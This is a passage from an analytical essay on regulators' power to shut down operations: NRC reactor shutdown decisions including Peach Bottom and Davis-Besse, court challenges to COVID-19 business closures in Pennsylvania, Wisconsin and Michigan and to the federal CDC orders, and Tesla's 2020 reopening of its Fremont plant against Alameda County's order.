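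The owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, had to submit a detailed improvement plan before it could ask to restart the plant, and the NRC then used that plan to judge whether the plant was ready. In April 1989 the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to lift the order. By then the case involved 33 operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. Satisfying the NRC about the workforce took two years, compared with months for replacing pipe supports. GAO judged the NRC's handling of the restart reasonable but thought the agency needed criteria for such decisions (*Nuclear Regulation*, 1989).

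### Why the counts differ

GAO reported in 1987 that the NRC had shut five operating plants in 25 years. But GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) counts only one shutdown order in the NRC's 28-year history, at Peach Bottom. *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom*, by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, also calls this the "first and only occasion" on which the NRC ordered a plant to shut.

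The two GAO figures probably count different things. The 2004 report refers to enforcement orders against operating plants, and Peach Bottom was the only one shut for misconduct. In 1979 the reactor office ordered shutdowns over a design error, without accusing the owners of breaking any rule. The 1987 figure of five includes design cases. The 1979 orders covered five reactors at four sites, so GAO could have reached five by counting the sites and adding Peach Bottom, or by counting the 1979 reactors alone. The campaign group's broader claim is wrong, because the 1979 orders were clearly shutdown orders.

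Two other NRC actions may or may not count as shutdowns. In 1981 the NRC suspended the low-power licence of Diablo Canyon in California over its earthquake design, but the plant was not yet in full operation. In 1983 it sent orders about cracked recirculation pipes to some boiling-water reactors. The agency's 1987 letter lists the 1983 orders with those sent to groups of plants rather than with the shutdowns.

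### The plants that kept running

GAO's main concern in 1987 was the plants the NRC had left open. It examined five with long records of safety problems, none of which had received even an order to show cause:

| Plant | Problem the NRC knew about | What stopped the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, Ohio | Needed a third backup pump, which the NRC recommended in 1979; the owner agreed to install it in 1984 | Pump failures in June 1985, before the new pump was in place |
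| Rancho Seco, California | Repeated power losses in a control system; fixes recommended in 1979 not made | Another power loss in December 1985 |
| Pilgrim, Massachusetts | Management failings dating back to 1972 | The owner shut it in April 1986 |
| Browns Ferry, Alabama | Repeated violations and weak management | The owner shut it |
| Brunswick, North Carolina | Poor ratings from 1980; required safety tests missed for years | Nothing; it stayed open |

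The NRC's claim that owners shut down voluntarily was partly true, but Davis-Besse and Rancho Seco shut down only after equipment had failed. The NRC later admitted to Congress that Davis-Besse's equipment problems had posed an undue risk and that it had waited too long to insist on the pump.

In May 1986 members of a House subcommittee asked all five commissioners, who were applying the same words in the same statute, to define undue risk. James Asselstine thought the NRC should have shut Davis-Besse before its failures. Lando Zech knew of no incident at any plant in 1985 that met the standard. Frederick Bernthal did not think a shutdown was due until a plant began to have a series of failures, so an order could not prevent the first one. The chairman, Nunzio Palladino, said there was no undue risk because plants had equipment, trained staff and procedures to cope with many kinds of incident.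 Thomas Roberts gave no definition.

GAO recommended that the NRC write guidelines on the kinds of problems that would lead it to consider a shutdown. The NRC's research director objected that the agency could not write a "cookbook", since each plant had its own design and licence. GAO lists the recommendation as closed and not implemented. The NRC told GAO that the existing process was adequate and that it did not want published criteria against which the public and utilities could check its decisions.

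### Davis-Besse, 2001

In early 2001 Duke Energy found cracks in some of the nozzles that carry control rods through the reactor vessel's lid at its Oconee plant in South Carolina. Two cracks ran almost halfway around their nozzles. If a crack went far enough around, the water pressure could blow the nozzle out, letting cooling water escape from the reactor.

That August the NRC sent a bulletin to the owners of similar reactors, asking them to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The NRC can use a bulletin to require an answer but not an inspection, and a proper inspection required shutting down the reactor. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until its planned refuelling at the end of March 2002.

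NRC staff were not persuaded, and on 21 November 2001 they sent the commissioners a finished order (Travers, 2001, *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01*). Recent inspections had found leaks and cracks in the nozzles of all six other reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox, which also built Davis-Besse. No inspection of Davis-Besse had properly examined all 69 of its nozzles. The one in 2000 missed 24 because boric acid deposits from the cooling water hid them. The staff thought it "highly probable" that the reactor was already leaking and so breaking its licence.

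The order would have taken legal effect immediately but given FirstEnergy about a month, until 31 December, to shut down the reactor. FirstEnergy could not have restarted it until NRC staff had accepted the inspection results. The legal basis was that a "potentially hazardous condition" might exist and that the owner had not shown otherwise.

The staff intended to wait at least five working days before issuing the shutdown order. At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners and asked whether the company could do anything to change the agency's mind. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February 2002, to run the reactor at 598°F instead of 605°F, and to name an operator who would start the emergency cooling by hand in an accident. NRC managers asked the staff whether they were worried. Some were, but none said that a nozzle was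 likely to blow out. Within days the NRC accepted the offer.

Apart from the earlier shutdown date, the concessions were worth little. One NRC official called them "window dressing", since such a small drop in temperature would hardly slow a crack over seven weeks. The staff valued the dedicated operator, but later learned that FirstEnergy meant to give the job to someone with other duties.

Davis-Besse shut in mid-February. During the inspection, workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the lid and found three cracked nozzles, roughly what the staff had predicted. On 7 March they also found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through six inches of carbon steel, which nobody had predicted. Only a stainless steel lining three-sixteenths of an inch thick still held back the water. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack.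 If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The reactor stayed shut for two years.

The hole had probably been growing for several years, so the delay did not cause it. The NRC (2004) pointed out that a shutdown on 31 December would have revealed the same corrosion. But the delay kept the reactor running for another seven weeks with only its lining left at the hole, and the NRC had agreed to it without knowing how small the safety margin was.

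### What GAO and the NRC disagreed about

In 2004 GAO found that the NRC had no guidance for deciding when to shut a plant, so its staff had borrowed a procedure for judging changes to a licence. The procedure set out five principles, such as keeping adequate safety margins, but did not explain how to weigh them. According to the draft order, Davis-Besse met only one. GAO found no evidence that the NRC had analysed how FirstEnergy's concessions changed that assessment, and no record of the meeting at which it made the decision. The NRC did not explain its reasons to the company until a year later.

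GAO thought the NRC had put itself in a "Catch-22" because it wanted near-certain proof of a leak before ordering a shutdown, but only a shutdown could provide that proof. The NRC denied this, saying that its lawyers had not objected to the order and that it had not dropped the order for lack of legal grounds. If so, the NRC had the power to order the shutdown and chose not to use it. The NRC's own inspector general concluded that the decision was driven largely by a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, a factor the NRC had deliberately ignored in 1979 under Hendrie. The NRC disputed the inspector general's conclusion too, and GAO found nothing in the records to settle the matter.

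GAO and the NRC also disagreed about the risk. The NRC had estimated that the nozzle cracks raised the chance of core damage by about 1 in 18,500 a year, a risk GAO considered too high by the NRC's own standards. The NRC replied that the plant would run for only seven weeks and that the right figure was 1 in 200,000. (Seven weeks at the yearly rate gives closer to 1 in 140,000.) Both figures describe the same risk over different periods, but by the NRC's method almost any danger looks acceptable if the delay is short enough. Neither figure allowed for corrosion. The NRC had relied on FirstEnergy's assurances about the state of the lid, and it complained that GAO had neglected the company's duty to give complete and accurate information. The complaint was fair, but the NRC's own inspectors had also seen boric acid on the lid and had not recognised its significance.

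### The missing threshold

GAO repeated its 1987 advice, and the NRC again refused, arguing that licence conditions and other rules already covered the great majority of situations and that its most senior managers would decide the unusual ones after hearing from experts. The argument has some merit. Technical specifications work as thresholds, and owners do shut reactors to comply with them, while a list of shutdown conditions written in 2000 would not have included a hole in the vessel lid.

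Writing a guideline would not have required foreseeing the hole, however. The guideline could have settled how much evidence of a leak was enough to justify a shutdown, who had to produce it, and whether the owner's costs counted. In 1979 and 1987 the NRC answered these questions within days in favour of stopping. Stone and Webster had confirmed the error in the 1979 case, and witnesses had described the sleeping operators in the 1987 case. At Davis-Besse the evidence came from other companies' reactors, and the owner was arguing hard for delay. The draft order put the burden of proof on the owner, but after the negotiation that followed, the NRC's staff had to say that a nozzle was likely to fail.

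As of 2026, the regulation on immediately effective orders still does not specify a level of risk. Its test of public health, safety or interest was broad enough to allow the order the NRC drafted in 2001, but did not require the NRC to issue it.

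## Closing business premises: COVID-19 orders and the courts

On 19 March 2020 Governor Tom Wolf of Pennsylvania ordered every business in the state that was not "life sustaining" to close its premises. The order applied to furniture shops, golf courses and a candidate's campaign office. Unlike reactors, most of these had never needed permission to operate. By early April governors in about forty states had told people to stay at home, and most had closed businesses too. Owners, patients and state legislators soon asked judges to decide whether one official had the power to do this.

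### Emergency statutes and essential lists

These closures rested on the police power, which states exercise through statutes. Most states had both an emergency-management act, which gives special powers to a governor who has declared a disaster, and a public-health act, which lets health officials act against infectious disease. Wolf cited both. In Wisconsin, the head of the health department issued the order that was challenged in court. In California, county health officers acted first. On 16 March, the health officers of six counties around San Francisco signed orders that took effect at midnight, and one of those orders later led to Tesla's dispute with Alameda County.

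Justice Christine Donohue's opinion in *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf* (2020) reproduces Wolf's order, which forbade anyone to operate a place of business that was not on the life-sustaining list, even if the public never entered it. Offices and factories therefore closed along with shops, though people could still work from home. The order took effect immediately, but Wolf set enforcement to begin just after midnight on 21 March, then postponed it to 8 a.m. on Monday 23 March. Most firms therefore had between three and four days before enforcement began.

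The list ran to five pages. Officials began with the codes that federal statisticians use to sort firms by industry, and marked each industry as life-sustaining or not. They then brought most of the list into line with a federal advisory on sixteen sectors of critical infrastructure. The codes say nothing about which industries people need in order to live, and the staff who made that choice never wrote down a definition. Sam Robinson, a deputy chief of staff to Wolf, later testified that the meaning was "in some sense determined by what was on the list". Judge William Stickman (2020), in *County of Butler v. Wolf*, found that none of the team had a medical background and that the list changed ten times by 28 May. (The dates he gives are for the original and nine amendments.)

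Other states set different limits. Pennsylvania closed golf courses, while Wisconsin's April order let them open with restrictions but kept driving ranges and miniature golf closed.

Firms in Pennsylvania could apply for a waiver. The state received 42,380 requests in about two weeks, and the team deciding them grew from twelve people to forty. According to Stickman, the team granted 6,124 requests, refused 12,812, and told 11,636 applicants that they had not needed a waiver, which leaves nearly 12,000 requests unaccounted for. The state stopped taking requests on 3 April, largely because of the backlog. It then amended the list six more times, but firms that thought they qualified under a later version had no way to ask.

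### Police, sheriffs and licensing boards

Officials have to check that businesses comply with a closure order. Philadelphia told the Pennsylvania Supreme Court that it had neither the staff nor the protective equipment to monitor distancing inside every shop, and that closing most of them made monitoring possible. Robinson testified that the state had not enforced its orders aggressively, though police did cite some people for violations.

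The penalties were often small. Wisconsin's order carried a maximum penalty of a $250 fine and 30 days in jail, and a busy bar could earn back the fine in an evening. Enforcement also depended on local officials, who might disagree with the order. In April 2020, four sheriffs in northern Michigan said they would not strictly enforce parts of Governor Gretchen Whitmer's restrictions.

States had a stronger threat against trades that needed a licence, such as barbering, than against businesses that didn't, such as furniture shops. When Karl Manke, a barber in Owosso, Michigan, reopened his shop in May 2020 against Whitmer's orders, the state's licensing department suspended his licences within days. The suspension threatened his right to work after the emergency ended.

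### Did the disaster law cover a virus? Pennsylvania, April 2020

On 24 March five petitioners asked the Pennsylvania Supreme Court to strike down Wolf's order. They were an estate agent, a golf course, a laundry, a land company and the campaign committee of Danny DeVito, a candidate for the state legislature (not the actor). While the case was pending, the state removed the laundry and the land company from the list of businesses ordered to close.

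The court bypassed the lower courts by using its "King's Bench" power, which a Pennsylvania statute defines as the powers English judges had in 1722. It ruled for Wolf on the written briefs, without oral argument, on 13 April, 25 days after the order.

Pennsylvania's Emergency Code lets the governor control "the occupancy of premises" in a disaster area. The petitioners argued that a disease was not a disaster, because the statute lists events such as hurricanes, floods and explosions but no illness. Donohue answered that the listed events had nothing in common except the harm they do, and that the list ends with any "other catastrophe" that causes such harm. The petitioners also said that nobody had found the virus at their premises. She replied that the virus spreads between people, many of whom have no symptoms, so the disaster area included any place where two people could meet.

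Due process was the harder question. Donohue relied on *Hodel*, the 1981 mining case, and agreed that Wolf could not have given every business in the state a hearing before closing it. But she rejected his lawyers' claim that he owed the businesses no process. Because the closures were temporary, she found the waiver system adequate and rejected the petitioners' claim for compensation.

Owners who were refused a waiver received a form letter. Donohue conceded that the system lacked transparency but held that these owners had no right of appeal, because the state constitution grants appeals from administrative agencies and neither the governor nor the health secretary is an agency. Unlike the golf course, a reactor owner under an immediately effective order can demand a hearing.

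Four justices joined the whole opinion, and three dissented in part. On 6 May, the U.S. Supreme Court refused the petitioners' request to suspend the order, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

### Did the health department skip a step? Wisconsin, May 2020

On 16 April, Andrea Palm, head of Wisconsin's Department of Health Services, issued Emergency Order 28, which extended the state's stay-at-home rules and business closures to 26 May. Governor Tony Evers had declared an emergency in March, but Palm relied only on her department's own power to control infectious disease. The legislature sued five days after she issued the order.

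On 13 May 2020, 27 days after the order, the Wisconsin Supreme Court struck down everything in it except the closure of schools, by four votes to three (*Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm*). Wisconsin law defines a rule to include any "general order of general application", and the legislature has a say in how agencies make rules. Palm's lawyers argued that a temporary order about one outbreak was not of general application. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack held that it was, because it bound everyone in the state, including people who arrived after Palm signed it. Because Palm had not followed any rulemaking procedure, her order was unenforceable.

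Henning and Grosz (2020), lawyers for the legislature, put the minimum time for issuing an emergency rule at about two weeks in their briefing *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm*. If a statewide closure required such a rule, the department could not impose one within hours, however fast a disease was spreading. Justice Brian Hagedorn, a conservative who dissented, thought the legislature could not have meant that. He argued that an order confined to one outbreak is not a rule because it does not govern future outbreaks.

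Palm could have corrected the procedural mistake by reissuing the order as a rule by the end of May, but the majority also held that the order exceeded her department's powers. Although the statute allows the department to take "all emergency measures" against communicable diseases, Roggensack refused to read such loose wording as a power to confine people to their homes and close businesses.

The legislature had asked for a short delay so that the department could write an emergency rule. The majority did not grant one, though Roggensack wrote separately that she would have waited until 20 May. Some bars reopened that night. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2020) called Wisconsin the only state to end a stay-at-home order through a court decision, and noted that the ruling did not depend on any constitutional right. Evers's administration gave up on a replacement rule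 within a week.

Some closures returned despite the ruling. According to the law firm Axley's note *Wisconsin Supreme Court Invalidates Safer at Home Order*, Dane County, which includes Madison, quickly adopted the wording of Palm's order with two changes to the definitions. The ruling settled what the state health department could do and expressly left the governor's emergency powers alone.

### Had the legislature given away too much? Michigan, October 2020

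Two statutes gave Michigan's governor emergency powers. Under a 1976 act, an emergency ended after 28 days unless the legislature extended it, while a 1945 act set no time limit.

Michigan Governor Gretchen Whitmer declared an emergency under both the 1945 and 1976 state emergency laws on 10 March 2020, and the legislature extended it only to 30 April. That day she ended the emergency under the 1976 law, immediately declared a new one on the same grounds, and announced that the emergency under the 1945 law was continuing. Three medical practices and a patient who had missed a knee replacement sued in federal court over her 20 March order barring non-essential medical procedures. The judge asked the Michigan Supreme Court what state law allowed.

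The Michigan Supreme Court decided *In re Certified Questions from the United States District Court* on 2 October 2020, 196 days after that order. All seven justices agreed that Whitmer could not restart the 28-day clock by ending an emergency and declaring it again. By four to three, the court also struck down the whole 1945 Act, which let the governor issue any order that was "reasonable" and "necessary" to protect life and property, for as long as the governor thought the emergency lasted. Justice Stephen Markman wrote for the majority that a legislature may delegate power only with standards to guide its use, and that the standards must be stricter when the power is broad or lasts a long time. He thought the words "reasonable" and "necessary" did not restrain the governor.

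Chief Justice Bridget McCormack replied that courts had struck down delegations only when a statute contained no standards at all, and that a law about unforeseen emergencies could hardly be more precise. Her objection is strong because such a law is meant to cover events its drafters cannot describe. Markman's better argument was about time, since a vague power that expires in a month is much less dangerous than one that ends when its holder chooses.

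The ruling's practical effect was limited. ICLE (2020), which trains Michigan lawyers, explained that the ruling had no immediate legal effect, so Whitmer's orders stood for the time being. The Michigan Supreme Court soon refused a request to delay the ruling's effect in *Midwest Institute of Health, PLLC v Governor of Michigan*. By then the state health director had reissued many of the restrictions under the public-health code, and in November he used the same code to close indoor dining. Markman had noted that the decision left the governor and legislature many ways to act together, but the administration acted without the legislature.

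### Was the list itself arbitrary? Pennsylvania again, September 2020

Four counties, several politicians and a group of small businesses challenged Wolf's orders in federal court in May. Stickman dismissed the counties from the case because they have no constitutional rights against the state that created them. He heard eighteen witnesses over two days in July and ruled for the remaining plaintiffs on 14 September, 179 days after the closure order. By then Wolf had suspended the closures but not rescinded them, so he could bring them back.

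Wolf's lawyers argued that judges should be especially deferential in a health emergency, citing *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, a 1905 case in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination. Stickman disagreed, writing that it was "no longer March." He drew on a dissent by Justice Samuel Alito, who had written that courts might tolerate "very blunt rules" at the start of an emergency but should expect better ones as officials learned more.

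Although he had refused to defer, Stickman reviewed the closures under the rational basis test, the most lenient the courts apply, which requires only a reasonable link to a legitimate aim. He found that they failed because the officials had no definition of "life-sustaining", kept changing the list and ended the waivers while the list was still changing. One plaintiff, a furniture and appliance shop, lost about $300,000 in sales while Walmart and Home Depot stayed open selling the same goods. Stickman thought it paradoxical to try to keep people apart by sending them all to the largest shops. He held that the closures violated both due process and equal protection.

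Stickman's argument about deference depends on six months having passed, but the faults he found date mostly from the weeks in which officials wrote and revised the list. On that reasoning the closure was unlawful from the start. The delay did give him more evidence. In April Donohue had only briefs, in which the state said that using industry codes treated similar firms alike, while Stickman had Robinson's sworn testimony about how officials had filled in the list.

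Higher courts never decided whether he was right. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit stayed his judgment on 1 October, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Federal Judge Rules Pennsylvania Lockdown and Business Closure Orders Violate US Constitution* (2020). In August 2021 the court ruled in *County of Butler v. Governor of Pennsylvania* (2021) that the case was moot, because the orders had expired and the governor had lost the power to reissue them. The judges vacated the judgment, which left it with no legal force.

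### The federal orders: cruise ships and evictions

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a federal agency with no police power, relied on a section of the Public Health Service Act of 1944 that lets it make regulations to stop disease from spreading between states or from abroad. The section's examples of such measures include inspection, fumigation and disinfection.

On 14 March 2020 the CDC used this power to stop cruise ships from sailing, a day after the industry's main trade association announced a voluntary suspension. The ban lasted until the end of October, when the agency replaced it with conditions for resuming cruises, including trial voyages. Florida sued in April 2021, and on 18 June a federal judge, Steven Merryday, held that the conditions probably exceeded the CDC's authority. His injunction covered ships using Florida's ports. An appeals court suspended the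 injunction, then reinstated it six days later.

Ships carrying infected passengers between ports are close to what Congress had in mind in 1944, but evictions are much further from it. In September 2020 the CDC forbade landlords to evict tenants who declared that they could not pay, reasoning that people who lost their homes would crowd in with others and spread the virus. Landlords sued, and in June 2021 the U.S. Supreme Court left the ban in place by five votes to four. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who supplied the fifth vote, thought the ban was unlawful but noted that it would expire within weeks. The CDC let it expire, then on 3 August issued a new ban for counties where the virus was spreading quickly, which covered most of the country.

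The Court blocked the new eviction ban on 26 August, by six votes to three, in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*. The majority said that fumigation and the other measures listed in the statute act directly on disease, while an eviction ban affects it only indirectly. It also expected Congress to clearly authorize an agency to use power over so much of the economy. The three dissenters thought the statute's general words were broad enough to cover the ban, and that the Court should not have stepped in before full argument while infections were rising.

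### Do courts defer less as an emergency lengthens?

Alito and Stickman both thought that courts should defer at first and less as time passes, and many people believe that this is what happened. The main rulings fit that account only roughly:

| Ruling | Time since the order | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf* | 25 days | 4–3, with the three dissenting in part | Closure upheld |
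| *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm* | 27 days | 4–3 | Closure struck down |
| *Paradise Concepts v. Wolf* | About five and a half months | One judge | Challenge dismissed |
| *County of Butler v. Wolf* | 179 days | One judge | Closure struck down, later vacated |
| *In re Certified Questions* | 196 days | 7–0 on the 1976 Act, 4–3 on the 1945 Act | Governor's powers struck down |
| Florida's cruise case | 231 days | One judge | Conditions blocked in Florida |
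| *Alabama Association of Realtors* | 356 days from the first ban, 23 from the last | 6–3 | Eviction ban blocked |

Palm lost within a month of issuing her order, only two days further into it than Wolf was into his when he won. *Paradise Concepts* is a better counterexample, because it concerned the same closure order as *Butler* and was decided only two weeks earlier (Reed Smith (2020) names the case). Spotlight PA (2020) quotes the judge, Barclay Surrick, as "skeptical" of challenges to emergency action in a once-in-a-lifetime health crisis. He thought the restrictions were temporary and so did no lasting damage to the owners' rights. In *Butler*, Stickman called the same restrictions open-ended.

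The judges' politics explain the results at least as well as the dates of the rulings do. In Michigan, the four justices who struck down the 1945 Act were Republican nominees, and the three who would have kept it were Democratic nominees. Bill Clinton had appointed Surrick, and Donald Trump had appointed Stickman. But party does not explain everything, since Hagedorn sided with Wisconsin's two liberal justices and all seven Michigan justices agreed about the 1976 Act.

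The U.S. Supreme Court's shift on worship limits seems to reflect a change in its membership rather than fading patience. The court refused to lift California's limits in May 2020 and turned away a Nevada church in July, as JPHMP Direct's *Federal Court in Pennsylvania Finds Governor’s COVID-19 Restrictions Unconstitutional* recounts. In November it blocked New York's limits. All three votes were five to four. Between July and November, Justice Amy Coney Barrett replaced Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, and none of the other eight justices switched sides.

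There is also no reliable success rate to test the claim against. Wietelman (2020), in *Constitutional Challenges to Pandemic Restrictions*, wrote in September 2020 that most courts had so far declined to strike down orders except in narrow rulings, but this was a lawyer's impression of the cases rather than a count. A count would also have to define a win, since the *Butler* plaintiffs won in September 2020 but their judgment no longer had any effect a year later.

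Duration did matter where the law made it relevant. Michigan's 1976 Act had a 28-day limit, and the lack of a limit in the 1945 Act was one reason the state supreme court struck it down. Kavanaugh's vote in June 2021 to leave the eviction ban in place depended on the ban being about to end. In *DeVito*, decided in April 2020, Donohue treated the closure as temporary partly because the legislature could end the emergency at any time. Less than three months later, the same court weakened that safeguard by ruling in *Wolf v. Scarnati* that a resolution to end the emergency needed the governor's signature, so in practice legislators needed enough votes to override a veto.

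The legal question in a case predicted the outcome better than the date did. Business owners who claimed a constitutional right to stay open mostly lost, and the notable exception, *Butler*, was later vacated. Challengers did better when they argued that the wrong official had acted, or had used the wrong statute or procedure. Governments could also get around those rulings more easily, as Dane County and Michigan's health director did within days.

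### Legislatures rewrite the powers

Early in 2021 legislators in Kentucky and Ohio limited emergency powers without waiting for the courts, overriding their governors' vetoes. Kentucky's law ended most emergency orders after 30 days unless the legislature extended them, and Ohio's let legislators cancel health orders. That July Michigan's legislature approved a citizens' petition repealing the 1945 Act that the court had already struck down.

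Pennsylvania went furthest by amending its constitution. In May 2021 voters approved an amendment that ends a disaster declaration after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and lets a simple majority of legislators end one sooner without the governor's signature. The amendment overrode *Wolf v. Scarnati*, and within weeks legislators used it to end the emergency Governor Wolf had declared in March 2020.

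The amendment dealt with the governor's disaster powers, but Wolf's closure order had also cited the public-health statutes. Judge Kent Jordan, concurring when the Third Circuit dismissed the *Butler* appeal, pointed out that Wolf's administration still claimed the health secretary could close non-essential businesses without a disaster declaration. The court did not decide whether that was right.

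## Tesla's reopening of its Fremont factory against a county order

On 11 May 2020 Elon Musk, chief executive of the electric car company Tesla, announced on Twitter that the company's factory in Fremont, California, was making cars again in breach of Alameda County's closure order. Tesla had asked a federal court to strike down the order two days earlier, but Musk did not wait for a ruling. The factory was Tesla's only American car plant and employed about 10,000 people.

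### A week late in March

Dr Erica Pan, Alameda County's interim health officer, signed the first order on 16 March. The county's *Order of the County Health Officer to Shelter in Place* (2020) listed 21 kinds of essential business, which included car repair but not car manufacture. Other firms could continue only "Minimum Basic Operations", such as security, payroll and protecting the value of their stock. Breaking the order was a misdemeanour, and Pan asked the sheriff and local police chiefs to enforce it.

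On 17 March the sheriff announced on Twitter that Tesla was "not an essential business" under the order, but the company kept building cars. The next day Reuters reporters saw employees and container lorries arriving as usual, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Tesla factory operating normally despite coronavirus lockdown order*.

The Los Angeles Times' *How Tesla fought to keep its Fremont factory open despite coronavirus restrictions* (2020) reconstructs the following days from public records. Pan sent word that she considered the plant a public health risk. On 19 March Tesla's representatives met Fremont's police chief, Kimberly Petersen, and agreed to a staged shutdown that would end vehicle production on 23 March. Petersen said the company could keep operating if it switched to making ventilators.

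That same day Governor Gavin Newsom issued a statewide stay-at-home order that let people in sixteen "critical infrastructure" sectors keep working. On 22 March Tesla's acting general counsel, Alan Prescott, told Petersen that the governor's order had replaced the county's, so the factory could stay open. When she rejected this argument, Prescott said Tesla would wind down because it was "the right thing to do". Musk had already given a different reason on Twitter, which was that Tesla's parts suppliers were shutting. Production stopped on 23 March, after the plant had run for seven days in breach of the county's order, and no prosecution followed.

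### The state reopens manufacturing

Pan issued a second order on 31 March and a third on 29 April. Under both, the stricter rule applied wherever state and county rules differed. Alameda County Public Health Department's *Alameda County Revised Shelter in Place Order* (2020) let building sites, estate agents and garden nurseries resume work from 4 May, but it left manufacturing closed and ran to the end of May. On the day Pan signed it, Musk told stock analysts that such orders were "fascist".

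On 4 May, Newsom set out his own plan for reopening. The State of California's *Executive Order N-60-20* (2020) required the state's health officer to decide which counties could ease restrictions faster than the state. It did not limit local health officers' existing authority to impose "more restrictive" measures. On 7 May, the state announced that manufacturers could reopen from 8 May if they assessed the risks and wrote a protection plan for each site.

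Musk meant to restart production that Friday, 8 May. At one o'clock the county said Tesla "must not reopen", according to the Los Angeles Times' *It’s not safe to reopen Tesla factory, Alameda County tells Elon Musk* (2020).

### The lawsuit of 9 May

Tesla sued the county on Saturday. Musk called Pan "unelected & ignorant" and threatened to move the company's operations out of California, naming Texas and Nevada. (Tesla did move its headquarters to Texas in 2021, but it kept the Fremont factory.)

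In its complaint, Tesla (2020) argued mainly that the state constitution forbids counties to make rules that conflict with state law. It accepted that a county could add restrictions on matters the governor had not addressed, but not that it could close a business he had expressly allowed to operate. His March order had allowed vehicle manufacturing. Tesla's distinction is hard to apply because almost any stricter local rule forbids something the state allows. If Tesla was right, the authority that Newsom had preserved for counties on 4 May was very limited. But state officials had helped create the confusion. On their website, they answered the question of whether the governor's order superseded local ones with only "This is a statewide order."

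The company also claimed that the county was treating it irrationally, since Tesla could operate in neighbouring San Joaquin County, where infection rates were "substantially similar". But Tesla's own figures put Alameda's rate about 45 per cent higher, at 114.6 cases per 100,000 people against 79.3 in San Joaquin. Tesla had a better argument about procedure, because it had learned from a tweet that the county did not consider it essential and had no formal way to contest that decision.

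The complaint asked for a permanent injunction, which a court grants at the end of a case, but not a temporary one. A ruling would almost certainly have come after the order expired on 31 May, so the suit could do little to reopen the plant quickly.

### Reopening and settlement

Some production lines had already run over the weekend, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report cited in Transport Topics' *Alameda County Orders Tesla’s Fremont Plant to Stop Production*. On Monday 11 May, thousands of employees' cars filled the car park. Musk wrote that he would be on the line with everyone else and added, "If anyone is arrested, I ask that it only be me."

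The county notified Tesla that it was violating the county's order. Colleen Chawla, who ran the county's health agency, wrote to the company's head of safety that Tesla must keep to minimum operations until the two sides agreed on a plan. Fremont's police said on Tuesday that they did not intend to arrest or fine anyone.

By ten o'clock that night, the county had reached a deal with Tesla. If the company added some safety measures to its plan and infection figures did not worsen, it could "begin to augment" its minimum operations that week and possibly reopen fully the next. Tesla also had to report every positive test among its workers to the county. A police lieutenant visited the factory on Wednesday to check screening, distancing and masks. Transport Topics' *Police Visit Tesla Plant, Underscoring Confusion on Lockdown Loosening* notes that Tesla knew about the visit in advance.

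The county's wording made a breach sound like an early stage of compliance. Its order defined minimum operations as little more than protecting inventory and paying staff, but The Press Democrat's *Tesla, Alameda County reach agreement to continue operations* reports that the plant was in full operation on Tuesday.

Tesla officially resumed full production on 18 May. The same day, Pan issued an order allowing all manufacturing that the state permitted. Tesla dropped its suit two days later, so no court ruled on whether the county could be stricter than the state.

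### What the county could have done

The county could have asked prosecutors to bring misdemeanour charges. Under California's Health and Safety Code section 120295, each day of a violation is a separate offence, punishable by a fine of $50 to $1,000, up to 90 days in jail, or both. One defendant would have faced at most $7,000 in fines for a week of production, while Tesla had reported $8 billion in cash at the end of March. Jail was a more serious threat, but Musk had volunteered for arrest, and arresting him in front of cameras would have helped him more than the county.

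A conviction was also uncertain. The statute punishes violations of certain sections of the health code. Tesla argued that most of those sections set duties for health officials, and that the few that bind private citizens concern the quarantine or isolation of people who may be infectious. Prosecutors in Los Angeles were less cautious, and CalMatters (2020) reported that 60 businesses there were facing misdemeanour charges for opening too early.

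The county could instead have asked a judge for an injunction. Its second order had declared any breach a public nuisance, a standard ground for an injunction. This would have been a much stronger threat than the fines, because a judge can punish disobedience as contempt of court and keep raising the penalty. But the county would have had to defend its authority against Newsom's orders quickly, and if it had lost, other manufacturers could have reopened too.

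Closing the plant by force would have meant police officers turning away thousands of workers. Pan, the county's health officer, could only request this from the Fremont police, who answered to the city. Vinnie Bacon, a Fremont councilman, said that the police were the enforcement agency but were "not stepping in" while the county and Tesla were negotiating. Pan also had no operating licence to suspend, whereas Michigan officials had suspended the licence of Karl Manke's barber shop that week.

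The county had a strong reason to negotiate, because the two sides had nearly reached an agreement. A New York Times report from that weekend, copied on News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to news stories, quotes Scott Haggerty, the county supervisor for Fremont. He said he had been confident that they were close to agreeing to reopen on 18 May, but that Musk would not wait. Any prosecution would have taken longer than the week in dispute.

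### Why Tesla stopped in March and not in May

The small fines and the number of jobs at the plant do not explain why Tesla defied the order in May after giving way in March, because both were the same in March. The small fines probably did make it easier to ignore the order for a week each time, and by May the company knew it had already done so once without being punished.

Prescott had already raised the legal disagreement between state and county on 22 March and dropped it in the same meeting. But by 8 May the state had decided that manufacturing in general was safe enough to resume, so Musk could claim to be following the governor. Newsom could have replied that his own order let counties be stricter. Instead he spoke of his "great reverence" for Tesla's technology and said he expected the county and the company to work things out. That left a county health officer to face one of the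 state's largest manufacturers without the governor's public support.

In March Tesla was also about to run out of parts, so obeying the order hurt it less than it seemed to. In May the shutdown itself was the main obstacle to production, and the company needed cash. It had opened a factory in Shanghai, but the Los Angeles Times reported that its agreements in China barred it from sending money home until it had repaid more than $1 billion in loans there.

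President Donald Trump's support came too late to explain the reopening. On 12 May, when the plant was already running, he tweeted that California should let Tesla open "NOW". The tweet may have put pressure on the county that day, but 18 May was already under discussion as a reopening date. Musk's 9 May threat to leave California also came too late, because the talks were already well advanced.

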